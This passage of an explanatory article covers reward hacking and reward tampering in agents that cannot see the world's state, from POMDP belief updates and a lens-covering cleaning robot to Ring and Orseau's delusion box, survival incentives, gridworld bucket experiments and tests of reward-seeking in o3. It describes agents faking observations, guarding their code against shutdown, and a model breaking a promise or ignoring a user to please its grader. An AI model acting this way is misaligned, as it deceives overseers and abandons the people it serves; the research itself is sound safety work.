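# Reward signals in agents that cannot see the state of the world

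## State, observation, belief and reward

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that edits files. Reinforcement learning is the branch of the field in which agents improve by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time.

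Almost no real agent sees the full state of its world, although the simplest treatments assume that it does. A robot with a camera and perhaps a few touch sensors has to work out from them where it is and what its last action achieved. The reward also depends on observation, because a device, a program or a person must look at the world to produce it. That observation can be wrong, and sometimes the agent itself can cause the error. A high reward is therefore good evidence of success in some set-ups and no evidence in others, and we need some vocabulary to tell them apart.

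Most of this vocabulary comes from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the standard model of acting without seeing the state of the world. Operations researchers developed it, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set it out for AI. The paper's motivating example is a robot finding its way around a large office building. Its wheels slip, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It has to choose its next move even when it is almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor but doesn't know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh.

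### The pieces of a POMDP

A simpler example shows how the model works. A robot in a dirty room can clean, slide a picture of a tidy floor over its lens, or wait. If it cleans, the room ends up clean with probability 0.8. Its sensor, which has two possible readings, then reads "clean" with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and 0.2 if it is still dirty. If the robot covers the lens with the picture, the sensor reads "clean" whatever the room looks like.

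| Piece | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | every full condition the world can be in | room clean, room dirty |
| Actions, A | what the agent can do | clean, cover the lens, wait |
| Observations, Ω | what the sensors can deliver | "clean", "dirty" |
| Transition rule, T(s, a, s′) | probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ | cleaning turns a dirty room clean with probability 0.8; covering and waiting leave it dirty |
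| Observation channel, O(s′, a, o) | probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′ | "clean" with probability 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the room; with probability 1 after covering |
| Reward, R(s, a) | expected reward for taking action a in state s | counting 1 for a clean room and 0 for a dirty one: 0.8 for cleaning, 0 for covering or waiting |

"Markov" in the name means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

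Two features of the table matter for what follows. First, the reward depends on states and actions, so it measures what happens to the room, and nothing in the definition lets the agent observe it. Second, the observation depends partly on the action, since what a robot sees depends on where it points its camera. Kaelbling and colleagues treat this as an advantage because their model needs no separate category for actions that gather information. Walking forward changes the robot's position and also lets it find out whether there was a wall. But the same part of the formula also allows for actions by which the robot blinds itself.

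### Belief

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep a probability for each state, given everything it has observed and done. This distribution is its belief. If the agent kept only the most likely state, it would not know how unsure it was, which matters because an unsure agent may do better to observe more before it acts.

After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, the new probability of state s′ after action a and observation o is

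$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each possible state after the action. The factor in front of it weights that prediction by how likely the observation is in that state, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

The robot starts out certain that the room is dirty. After it cleans, but before it checks the sensor, its belief that the room is clean is 0.8. Suppose the sensor then reads "clean". The probability that the room is clean and the sensor reads "clean" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the probability that the room is dirty and the sensor reads "clean" is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The new belief is 0.72 / 0.76, or about 0.947. If the robot waits and takes another reading, with errors independent of the first, a second "clean" raises the belief to about 0.988. If the first reading had been "dirty", the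 belief would have fallen to 0.08 / 0.24, or one third.

If the robot covers its lens at the start, the sensor reads "clean" whether or not the room is clean. The reading is equally likely in both states, so the robot's belief doesn't change, and it remains certain that the room is dirty. A robot with a correct model of its own sensor therefore cannot fool itself by covering the lens, though it can fool anything that takes the reading at face value.

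Even failing to observe something gives an agent information if its observations are reliable. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The agent begins with equal belief in each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten, and does not see the goal, so its belief that it is in the easternmost cell rises from 0.333 to 0.450. After it tries to move east a second time and still does not see the goal, that belief rises to 0.736.

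*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) gives the same update but notes that computing it exactly is infeasible for any problem of reasonable size. Practical agents approximate the belief, or feed their past observations to a neural network that forms its own summary. In principle, though, a correctly computed belief contains everything in the agent's history that is relevant to the present state, and an agent that plans well over beliefs plans as well as any agent can without seeing the state.

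To plan this way, the agent scores an action by averaging the reward R over its belief. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, as if the agent were rewarded merely for believing that things are going well. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and the sensors, so the average equals the true expected reward. This argument depends on the model being correct, and computing rewards from beliefs creates its own problems when the model is wrong.

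### Two rewards for one robot

A learning agent usually has no R to average. Instead, it receives a number from an outside mechanism that somebody had to build. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates the intended reward, which encourages the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. For the cleaning robot, the intended reward is 1 if the room ends up clean. The obvious way to build an observed reward is to give a reward of 1 whenever the sensor reads "clean".

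| Behaviour | Expected intended reward | Expected observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0.2 |
| Clean | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 |
| Cover the lens | 0 | 1 |

The sensor is a decent guide for choosing between waiting and cleaning. But the behaviour in the third row scores highest, even though it leaves the room as dirty as it was.

The robot's incentive to cover the lens has little to do with the sensor's error rates. With a perfect sensor, cleaning would still earn only 0.8, because one attempt in five fails, while covering the lens would earn 1. Cleaning would have to succeed every time to earn as much.

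The robot is a numerical version of a fictional office-cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that did much to set the research agenda on accidents in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues suggest that if the robot earns reward for an environment free of messes, it might disable its vision, cover messes with something it cannot see through, or hide from people who would point out new ones. If it earns reward for not seeing any messes, it might close its eyes. Capping the largest possible reward, a remedy they consider for other failures, does not help here, because the robot earns no more with its eyes closed than it could in principle earn by cleaning.

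They file the example under reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) has a compact formal definition. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy π can expect under the observed reward R, and $J_{R^*}(\pi)$ for the same under the intended reward R*. A change of policy from π to π′ induces reward hacking if

$$J_R(\pi') > J_R(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{R^*}(\pi') < J_{R^*}(\pi).$$

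Switching from cleaning to covering the lens fits the definition of reward hacking, because observed reward rises from 0.76 to 1 while intended reward falls from 0.8 to 0. Switching from waiting to covering the lens does not quite fit, because waiting earns no intended reward, so there is none to lose. It seems natural to count this as reward hacking too, since observed reward rises and the room gets no cleaner.

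Amodei and colleagues list several causes of this kind of failure, including "partially observed goals" and "environmental embedding". A goal is partially observed when the task is to bring the world into some condition but the agent can confirm this only through imperfect perception, so the designer uses a reward that measures the condition imperfectly. Environmental embedding means that whatever computes the reward is a physical object in the same world as the agent, so a sufficiently capable agent could interfere with it. Interfering with the process that measures or computes the reward is called tampering. The older term "wireheading" is used when the agent sets its own reward directly.

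Amodei and colleagues also point out that a faithful reward based only on actions and observations always exists in principle. For the cleaning robot, the designer can easily write one that gives 0.947 for cleaning followed by a "clean" reading, one third for cleaning followed by a "dirty" reading, and nothing for covering the lens. The expected reward is then 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for covering. This works because there are only three actions and the designer has thought about all of them. In realistic tasks, the equivalent reward tends to depend on long stretches of history in complicated ways, and Amodei and colleagues judge it prohibitively hard to use.

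### Noise, blind spots and a channel the agent controls

A reward signal can be wrong in several ways, and how often it is wrong is a poor predictor of how much harm it does.

The mildest defect is random noise, where the chance of an error depends only on the true state. The robot's sensor has this kind of noise while its lens is uncovered. If a way of cleaning leaves the room clean with probability p, its expected observed reward is 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.7p. The slope is positive, so a method that is more likely to leave the room clean also has a higher expected reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the general rule that the slope is one minus the false positive rate minus the false negative rate. When the slope is zero, the signal carries no information, and when it is negative, failure has a higher expected reward than success.

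A designer who knows the error rates can correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang and colleagues (2018) construct a substitute reward whose average equals the true reward. For the cleaning robot, the substitute is about 1.143 for a "clean" reading and −0.286 for a "dirty" one. Cleaning then earns its true average reward of 0.8.

Recent evidence on noise comes mostly from language models trained on mathematics and programming problems, where an automatic checker, or verifier, marks each answer right or wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted the marks while training an 8-billion-parameter model to write code. At the noise rates they tried up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the clean run, and at 30% within about two, though the confidence intervals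 allow for larger losses. Gupta and Joshi report that one model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, against 75.9% without noise. They also report a model that collapsed at 30% flips. The slope at 30% is still 0.4, which should only slow learning, so the straight line is an idealisation of what happens in a finite training run.

When scores are noisy, an agent that picks the highest-scoring option out of many tends to pick a lucky one and overestimate its value. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people optimise for it. The agent can remove the overestimate by using Bayes' rule to discount high scores for luck, provided that it has a decent model of the noise and the computation is feasible.

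With systematic error, the channel is fixed but misreads some states far more often than others. Suppose the camera cannot see behind the sofa, and the sensor reads "clean" nine times in ten when all the dirt is there. Such rooms may be so rare that the sensor does very well in testing. But a robot that can reliably sweep dirt behind the sofa earns 0.9 for doing so, compared with 0.76 for cleaning. Training it on that reward will therefore make such rooms common.

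Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect under controlled conditions. They trained small language models on sums with decimals, where the right answer is beyond dispute, and planted faults in the verifier:

- Random errors delayed learning and left the final accuracy about the same.
- A verifier that wrongly rejected correct answers in one common format also caused only a delay. The model dropped the format and carried on learning.
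- A verifier that accepted near misses caused a stall. By about step 50 almost every wrong answer was close enough to pass, and with nearly everything earning full reward there was little left to learn from.
- A verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" ruined the model, which took to writing imitation code and making up the output.

Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy in that last case ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound verifier. When the magic word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, because a model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum. The collapse to 0.6% occurred even though the verifier wrongly accepted very few answers at the start of training. The main reason to distrust a single error rate as a measure of a reward signal's quality is that it describes the answers the model gives now, and training changes those answers.

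The remaining defect is that the agent's own action can change how it observes the state, and the covered lens is the pure case. With noise or a blind spot, the probability of each reading still depends on the room, and the robot can change it only by changing the room, for example by sweeping dirt behind the sofa. When the robot covers the lens, the reading no longer depends on the room, and the robot has chosen it. Correcting for known error rates then makes the problem worse. The correction gives a reward of 1.143 for each "clean" reading because it assumes that some true ones were missed, so covering the lens earns more reward than it did without the correction.

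Some influences on the channel are acceptable. A robot that turns its head, for example, changes what its camera delivers. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designer intends some range of variation in the relationship between world and reading, and they speak of tampering with the reward's input only when the agent pushes that relationship outside the range. One of their examples is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

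The distinction between a blind spot and a channel under the agent's control depends on what one includes in the state. If the state includes whether a picture covers the lens, then the camera is working perfectly, since it shows whatever is in front of it, and the robot has moved to a state in which the image is uninformative. Kaelbling and colleagues note that one can rewrite such models into one another by enlarging the set of states. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only the features that matter for the task, which for the robot means the dirt. The test is then whether the agent changes the dirt or changes how readings relate to it. This sorts most cases, including the sofa and the lens, but it relies on a prior judgement about which features matter.

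Everitt and colleagues expect an agent to have somewhat less incentive to tamper with the sensor that determines its reward if it also needs that sensor to act. For example, a robot that covers its only camera can no longer steer by it, and may need to steer to get reward later. This protection disappears when the reward comes from a separate camera that the robot does not need.

### Planning for reward and training on reward

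The argument so far has assumed that the agent takes the action with the largest expected reward. This is accurate for an agent that plans, which uses a model of what its actions lead to and computes the expected reward of each. If such a robot's objective is the observed reward, and its model includes the fact that a covered lens gives the reading "clean", it covers its lens without ever having tried it before. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that maximises a reward signal. If its programmers hold a button that delivers the reward, AIXI will use its intelligence to get control of the button. If the objective is instead the intended reward, averaged over beliefs as Kaelbling and colleagues do it, the same planner with the same model cleans the room.

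Most agents in use today are instead produced by a training algorithm that lets a policy act, looks at the reward that follows, and makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The policy need not predict or represent reward at all, and training reinforces only the actions it happens to try. Suppose the robot's policy covers the lens with a small probability q and otherwise cleans. For the simplest such algorithm, the average push towards covering is proportional to the gain in observed reward, 0.24, multiplied by q(1 − q). At q = 0.001 the push is some 250 times weaker than at q = 0.5, and at q = 0 there is none, however large the gain in reward would be. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern for the planted faults in the arithmetic experiments, where the damage tracked the reward for a trigger multiplied by how often the model produced that trigger at the outset.

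Safety researchers therefore ask what a planner's model contains and what the planner maximises, while for a trained policy they ask what it happened to find during training and how that carries over to new situations. Many systems mix the two, for instance by learning a model from experience and then planning with it.

People disagree about how closely a trained policy can come to resemble a planner for reward. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Alex Turner defends his 2022 position that this kind of training will not by itself produce systems whose main aim is the reward signal. He argues that when language models write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, they have found an unintended solution, which does not prove that they care about the reward. But he now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in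 2022, partly because language models have already read about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so they have thoughts about reward that the training can reinforce. One reader replied that current models do optimise reward in the weak sense that they push to "solve the task", and what they treat as the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI tested part of this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader, the automatic process that scores the model, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; the other implied the reverse. They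 then gave the copies a coding job that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Copies of a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time if they had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if they had learned that it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%.

A policy that had only picked up habits should not react so strongly to information about the grader. The result does not show whether the model pursues the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the definition that Højmark and colleagues use deliberately covers both. But we can no longer safely assume that a trained policy does not plan for reward, at least for language models late in a long run of reinforcement learning.

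## Agents that can rewrite their own inputs

A robot with a picture over its lens can produce only one false reading. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what an agent that plans as well as possible would do if it could give itself any reading it liked. They compared four such agents that differ only in what they maximise, and argued that three of them would feed themselves false observations.

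They call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments", reserving "theorem" and "proof" for more rigorous work. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) restates several of the arguments and likewise describes them as incomplete proofs in formal notation.

### The universal agent

All four agents are variants of AIXI, the theoretical reward-maximiser with unlimited computing power. Such an agent starts out knowing almost nothing about its world, so it treats every program that turns a sequence of actions into a sequence of observations as a possible world and gives each one a prior weight. AIXI gives a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler worlds get more weight. When an observation arrives, the agent discards every program that would have output something else. The remaining programs and their weights serve the same purpose as the belief in a POMDP.

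To choose an action, the agent considers every observation that might follow, the best action it could take after each of those, and so on into the future. The value of a history h, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, is

$$v(h) = w\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

Here u(h) is the utility of the history, a number between 0 and 1. The weight w sets how much the current time step counts, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability that the remaining programs assign to observation o after action a. No computer could carry out this calculation. Ring and Orseau use it because only an uncomputable agent is certain to find the best strategy, so nobody can blame its behavior on poor planning.

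Here the utility u depends on the history, so the state of the world affects it only through what the agent observes. In the POMDP of Kaelbling and colleagues, by contrast, reward depends on the state.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, which contains everything the designer cares about, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent's sensors. At every step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program d. The inner environment produces an observation, the box runs d on it, and the agent receives the output. Initially d passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it and so control how its observations are altered before it receives them.

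The agent has to infer from experience that the box exists and that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of this as their arguments require.

The box stands for any shortcut of this type, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward. Everitt and colleagues classify it as tampering with the input to the reward function, and treat rewriting the function itself as a separate problem. In one of their examples, an agent is rewarded for the diamonds it appears to have collected, so it feeds the reward function fake observations of diamonds.

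### Four agents and one box

| Agent | Utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the reward contained in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | yes, to display a reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment the observations show the goal reached, otherwise 0 | yes, to display success |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, otherwise 0 | yes, to display something predictable |
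| Knowledge-seeking | minus the prior probability of everything observed so far | not consistently |

The reward-seeker needs only a small program that overwrites the reward with 1 and leaves the rest of the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. "Delusion" is a slightly misleading word, since the agent need not believe anything false. Like the robot that covers its lens and remains certain that the room is dirty, it can know exactly what it has done, but its utility doesn't depend on the part of the world it has stopped attending to.

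The goal-seeker judges success from its observations alone. It can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the value of succeeding. Suppose the box needs at least j steps to display observations that count as success, and really reaching the goal takes k steps. If P is the agent's probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻ʲ and pursuing the real goal is worth at most 2⁻ᵏ. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 2ʲ⁻ᵏ. If faking success takes one step and reaching the goal takes five, the threshold is 1/16, so the agent will try the box even when it thinks the box probably doesn't exist. If both take the same number of steps, the threshold is 1, and this argument doesn't show that the agent would use the box.

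For the prediction-seeker, the result depends on how many mistakes it makes while learning. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent can make roughly −log₂ ρ errors while learning a world with prior weight ρ. If the world's program is 1,000 bits long, that can mean about 1,000 errors. The worlds that contain a box have more weight together than the true world has alone. If their weights add up to one part in 1,024, about ten errors are enough to convince the agent that it is in one of them, long before it has worked out which. It can then set the box to display a monotonous sequence and stop making mistakes. The sequence replaces all its sensor data, so the agent blinds itself. The goal-seeker generally has to blind itself as well.

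The knowledge-seeker gets the highest utility from observations that were as improbable as possible beforehand. In a deterministic world, this means eliminating as many candidate programs as it can. Trying the box may help it eliminate worlds without one. After that, the box only returns the output of a program the agent wrote, so the agent needs data from the inner environment to tell worlds with a box apart. Ring and Orseau make this argument for a version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true world, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

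They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that in random environments such an agent gets distracted by noise and stops trying to find out which world it is in. Aslanides (2016) demonstrates this in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implements AIXI and its relatives for small worlds in a web browser. When a tile next to the starting position emitted random observations, two versions of the knowledge-seeker stopped exploring and watched it indefinitely. Watching noise gives these agents a high score but teaches them nothing, just as the delusion box does for the other agents.

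Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that values an observation by how much it reduces the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in, so noise does not count as information. Aslanides tested the agents in a maze where the only noise came from a reward dispenser that worked three times in four. After 200 steps, the fixed agent had explored 98.8% of the maze, while the two older versions had explored 86.9% and 72.7%.

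Even the repaired agent would clean a room only when cleaning taught it something, so it is of little use to a designer who wants the room clean. Hibbard similarly objects that knowledge-seekers have very specialised utility functions, and proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations.

### How sure the reward-seeker has to be

The reward-seeker has to decide whether to use the box without being sure that it exists. Let P again be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it could earn without using the box.

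If the agent tries the box and the box exists, it earns 1 at every step. If there is no box, it earns 0 at worst. Trying the box is therefore worth at least P per step. If the agent leaves the box alone, it earns r on average in a world with a box, and at most 1 in a world without one, which makes this option worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent is bound to use the box when the first figure exceeds the second:

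$$P > Pr + 1 - P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

Ring and Orseau say that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, so it may do so earlier. Both bounds use assumptions that are very unfavorable to the box. They allow for the possibility that the agent loses all its reward if an attempt fails, and that honest work earns the maximum reward in a world without a box.

Less extreme assumptions give a much lower threshold. Suppose the agent looks 100 steps ahead, honest work gives a reward of r per step whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt loses one step's reward. Trying the box then has an expected total reward of 100P + 99r(1 − P), compared with 100r for honest work, so the agent tries it once P exceeds r / (100 − 99r).

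| Average reward without the box, r | Certain to use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r) | Threshold if a failed attempt costs one step in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.08 |

An agent that already gets high reward from honest work needs more evidence before it gives that work up, so rewarding it generously delays the change somewhat. But for any r below 1 the threshold is also below 1, so enough evidence will always take the agent past it.

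When the reward-seeker learns that a sensor reading can be faked, it therefore starts faking it, whereas a designer would hope it gave the reading less weight, as a careful investigator would. A correct model of its sensor protected the cleaning robot only when the robot's objective was defined on the state of the room. If the objective is defined on observations, a more accurate model only helps the agent exploit the sensor.

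Requiring the agent to prove that its plans are sound doesn't help either. Ring and Orseau mention the Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will raise its expected utility. It would also use the box, because using the box does raise its utility.

The assumption that P gets high enough is a weaker point in the argument. Hibbard grants that exploration can push P arbitrarily close to 1, but Aslanides points out that AIXI is known to explore too little. In one of the thesis's experiments, a similar agent began with a strong belief that the neighbouring squares were traps. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never found out. An agent that began with an equally strong belief that altering its inputs was harmful might never discover the box. Its good behaviour would then depend on a false belief, and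 could end if the agent learned the truth.

### When the agent can lose its code

So far the agents have risked nothing by using the box, because nothing could harm them. Ring and Orseau next put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside that environment runs whatever code is there. They also define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 for each step on which its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They claim that the best reward-seeker with a box behaves exactly like the best survival agent.

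While the original code is running, it sets the box to display a reward of 1. Once something else has replaced the code, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact. The survival agent's utility works the same way, so the same plan is best for both agents.

This needs some special conditions:

- The agent's code can take only two forms. It is either the original or a "simpleton" that repeats one action for ever and sets the box to display 0.
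- The agent can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about the world, including the true reward, through the rest of the observation. Otherwise it could not see threats coming.
- Both agents already know the true environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to assume that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way, but they don't prove it.

The equivalence between the reward-seeker and the survival agent depends largely on restricting the code to two forms. Suppose we allow a third program that only sets the box to display 1. If this program replaces the original code, the reward stays at 1, so the reward-seeker loses nothing, even though the survival agent loses everything it values. The reward-seeker protects its own code only as far as the supply of 1s depends on it. The equivalence is still a fair approximation if almost any change to the code would interrupt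 that supply, which is presumably what Ring and Orseau have in mind when they extend the result to real agents "under reasonable circumstances".

Even the approximate version matters, because an agent with a delusion box could be harmful as well as useless. If it plans ahead, it has reason to guard its future reward against anyone who might switch it off. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeker might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

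The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a conflict between faking their observations and watching for danger, because their fakes replace the whole observation. The reward-seeker avoids this conflict. A prediction-seeker can watch for threats only if it accepts prediction errors. The need to survive can also make an agent timid. Ring and Orseau describe a world that deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough that the world works this way, it never takes that action again, so it would not find out if the danger had passed. The knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, but survival alone has no value to it, and Ring and Orseau argue that its behaviour does not reduce to that of a survival agent.

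### A tile and a bucket

Aslanides built a small demonstration of a reward-seeking agent choosing to alter its own inputs. A planning agent searches a grid for a dispenser that gives reward. Another tile on the grid alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of about 10¹⁶, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles reliably. The agent explores normally until the tile comes within its planning horizon of six steps, then heads straight for it. After that, every action yields the maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful again.

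The agent heads for the tile before ever standing on it, so its model presumably already includes the tile's effect. The demonstration therefore leaves out the hard part of the theoretical problem, which is discovering the box. It shows what a planner does once its model includes the box, and Aslanides presents it as an illustration of something true almost by definition.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested agents that had to learn by trial and error. In their tomato-watering task, the agent waters plants by walking onto their squares, and each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent receives an observed reward equal to the number of tomatoes that look watered. If it steps onto the square with a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. A separate performance score, which the agent never receives,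 tracks the intended reward by counting the tomatoes that really are watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms that were standard at the time, A2C and Rainbow. A2C adjusts its policy directly according to the reward that follows its actions, while Rainbow learns to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They trained each algorithm for a million steps with each of 20 random seeds, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce the variance. Both algorithms learned to collect high reward by using the bucket but scored poorly on the tomatoes.

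Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the square isn't an ingenious solution, such as a switch for a sprinkler. An agent with a memory could find out by leaving the square, because a sprinkler would leave the tomatoes wet and a bucket would not. But it would earn no extra reward for checking or for acting on the answer. More generally, Leike and colleagues point out that an agent loses reward when it handles unfamiliar situations badly, so it has an incentive to improve, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

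### Whether a trained agent aims at reward

The tomato agents could have learned to go to the bucket without representing reward, since training only had to reinforce visits they first made at random. Alex Turner's 2022 objection starts from this point.

Turner imagines people training a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which mostly concern rubbish and bins. Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button. No plan to press the button has ever been reinforced, so it is unclear why the robot would want to press it. If the robot also understands training, it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects rubbish. That outcome is bad by its present aims, so it has a reason not to press the button.

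Some theorems guarantee convergence to reward-maximising behaviour, but Turner replies that their conditions fail in practice, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He accepts that AIXI would seize its reward signal, but denies that AIXI is the limit of anything people train. He aimed the argument mainly at methods like A2C that adjust a policy directly and have no separate model to plan with.

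Critics have disputed that restriction. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online forum question, cites a reply by the writer Gwern saying that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The poster asks for proofs or experiments that would show how broad that range is. Planners such as the one in the browser demonstration clearly fall within it, since they choose actions by computing expected reward.

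Another reply is that training selects for seeking reward, because once a system understands its situation well, a policy of doing whatever will earn reward outscores a policy of doing the task wherever the two differ. They will differ somewhere unless the reward tracks the task perfectly. Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for everything that went along with reward during training, such as finished tasks, and that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly want other things. This seems right for situations where reward and task never differed in training. Where they did differ, as they do with the bucket, selection favours reward. Turner acknowledges that an agent that hits the button early in training will learn to hit it more, and he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

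The newest evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues, who also ran their o3 experiment with neutral coding conventions, such as single or double quotation marks, in place of honesty. Over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's supposed preference tended to influence the model more as reinforcement learning went on. When the invented documents gave conflicting preferences to two authorities other than the grader, the model's tendency to favor one over the other changed comparatively little. In one transcript, which they say they picked for effect, a user asks for an odd number, but the model notices data indicating that the grader rewards even ones and disregards the request.

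The experiment measures only whose preferences a model follows, and a model could always follow the grader's preferences without ever interfering with how it receives its reward.

Ring and Orseau's argument still holds for an agent that chooses its actions by the observed reward it predicts. If such an agent is confident enough that it can write that reward itself, it will do so. Turner's objection does not affect this conclusion, but it does count against the broader reading by Leike and colleagues, who take the argument to show that any reinforcement learning agent will be vulnerable. A trained policy is vulnerable only if it comes across the box during training, or learns to pursue reward in general and then recognises the box as a way to get it.

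An experimenter could tell these cases apart by adding the bucket only after training. An agent that planned to maximize observed reward, and knew what the bucket does, would go to it without having tried it before, whereas a policy that had only learned to water tomatoes would probably keep watering them.

The survival result is harder to apply to trained policies because it depends on the agent foreseeing threats to its own code. The A2C agent had learned to stand in the bucket square, but nothing in its training would have taught it to hide from someone coming to take the bucket away.

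## Agents that score the world they infer

An agent is drawn to the bucket and the delusion box only because its objective is a function of its readings. Hibbard proposed that the agent should instead use its readings to infer the probable state of the world, and then score that state. People often judge things this way. Hibbard can't see his dogs as he writes, but he believes from their silence that they are resting in the kitchen, so he is content about their welfare. When he watches a film, he uses its false observations to update a model of a make-believe world and leaves his model of the real one unchanged.

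### Utility defined on a learned model

Hibbard's agent first looks for the most probable explanation of everything it has observed and done. Each candidate explanation is a program q with random elements and internal variables, some of which may never appear directly in any reading. If h is the history and ρ(q) is the program's prior weight, which is higher for shorter programs, the agent's world model is

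$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

The agent then scores the history by averaging over z, the possible histories of the model's internal variables:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, \lambda(h))\; u_{\lambda(h)}(h, z)$$

Kaelbling and colleagues average reward over a belief in much the same way, but their agent starts with a list of the possible states, whereas Hibbard's has to learn what the states are. Its designer can't write the utility function in terms of the model's variables, because the model doesn't exist yet, so the designer supplies a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent matches it to some part of its model later. Until then the agent follows a temporary objective that makes it learn.

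In the simpler of Hibbard's two small example worlds, a hidden yes-or-no variable keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a new random value. The agent observes the variable through a sensor that it can overwrite, and scores 1 whenever its last action correctly predicted the variable. If it leaves the sensor alone, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it keeps overwriting the sensor, it can only guess, so it averages 0.5.

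Experimenting with the delusion box teaches the agent what the box does and that the sensor and the variable are different things. When the agent uses the box to overwrite the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the best explanation of the history includes a separate variable.

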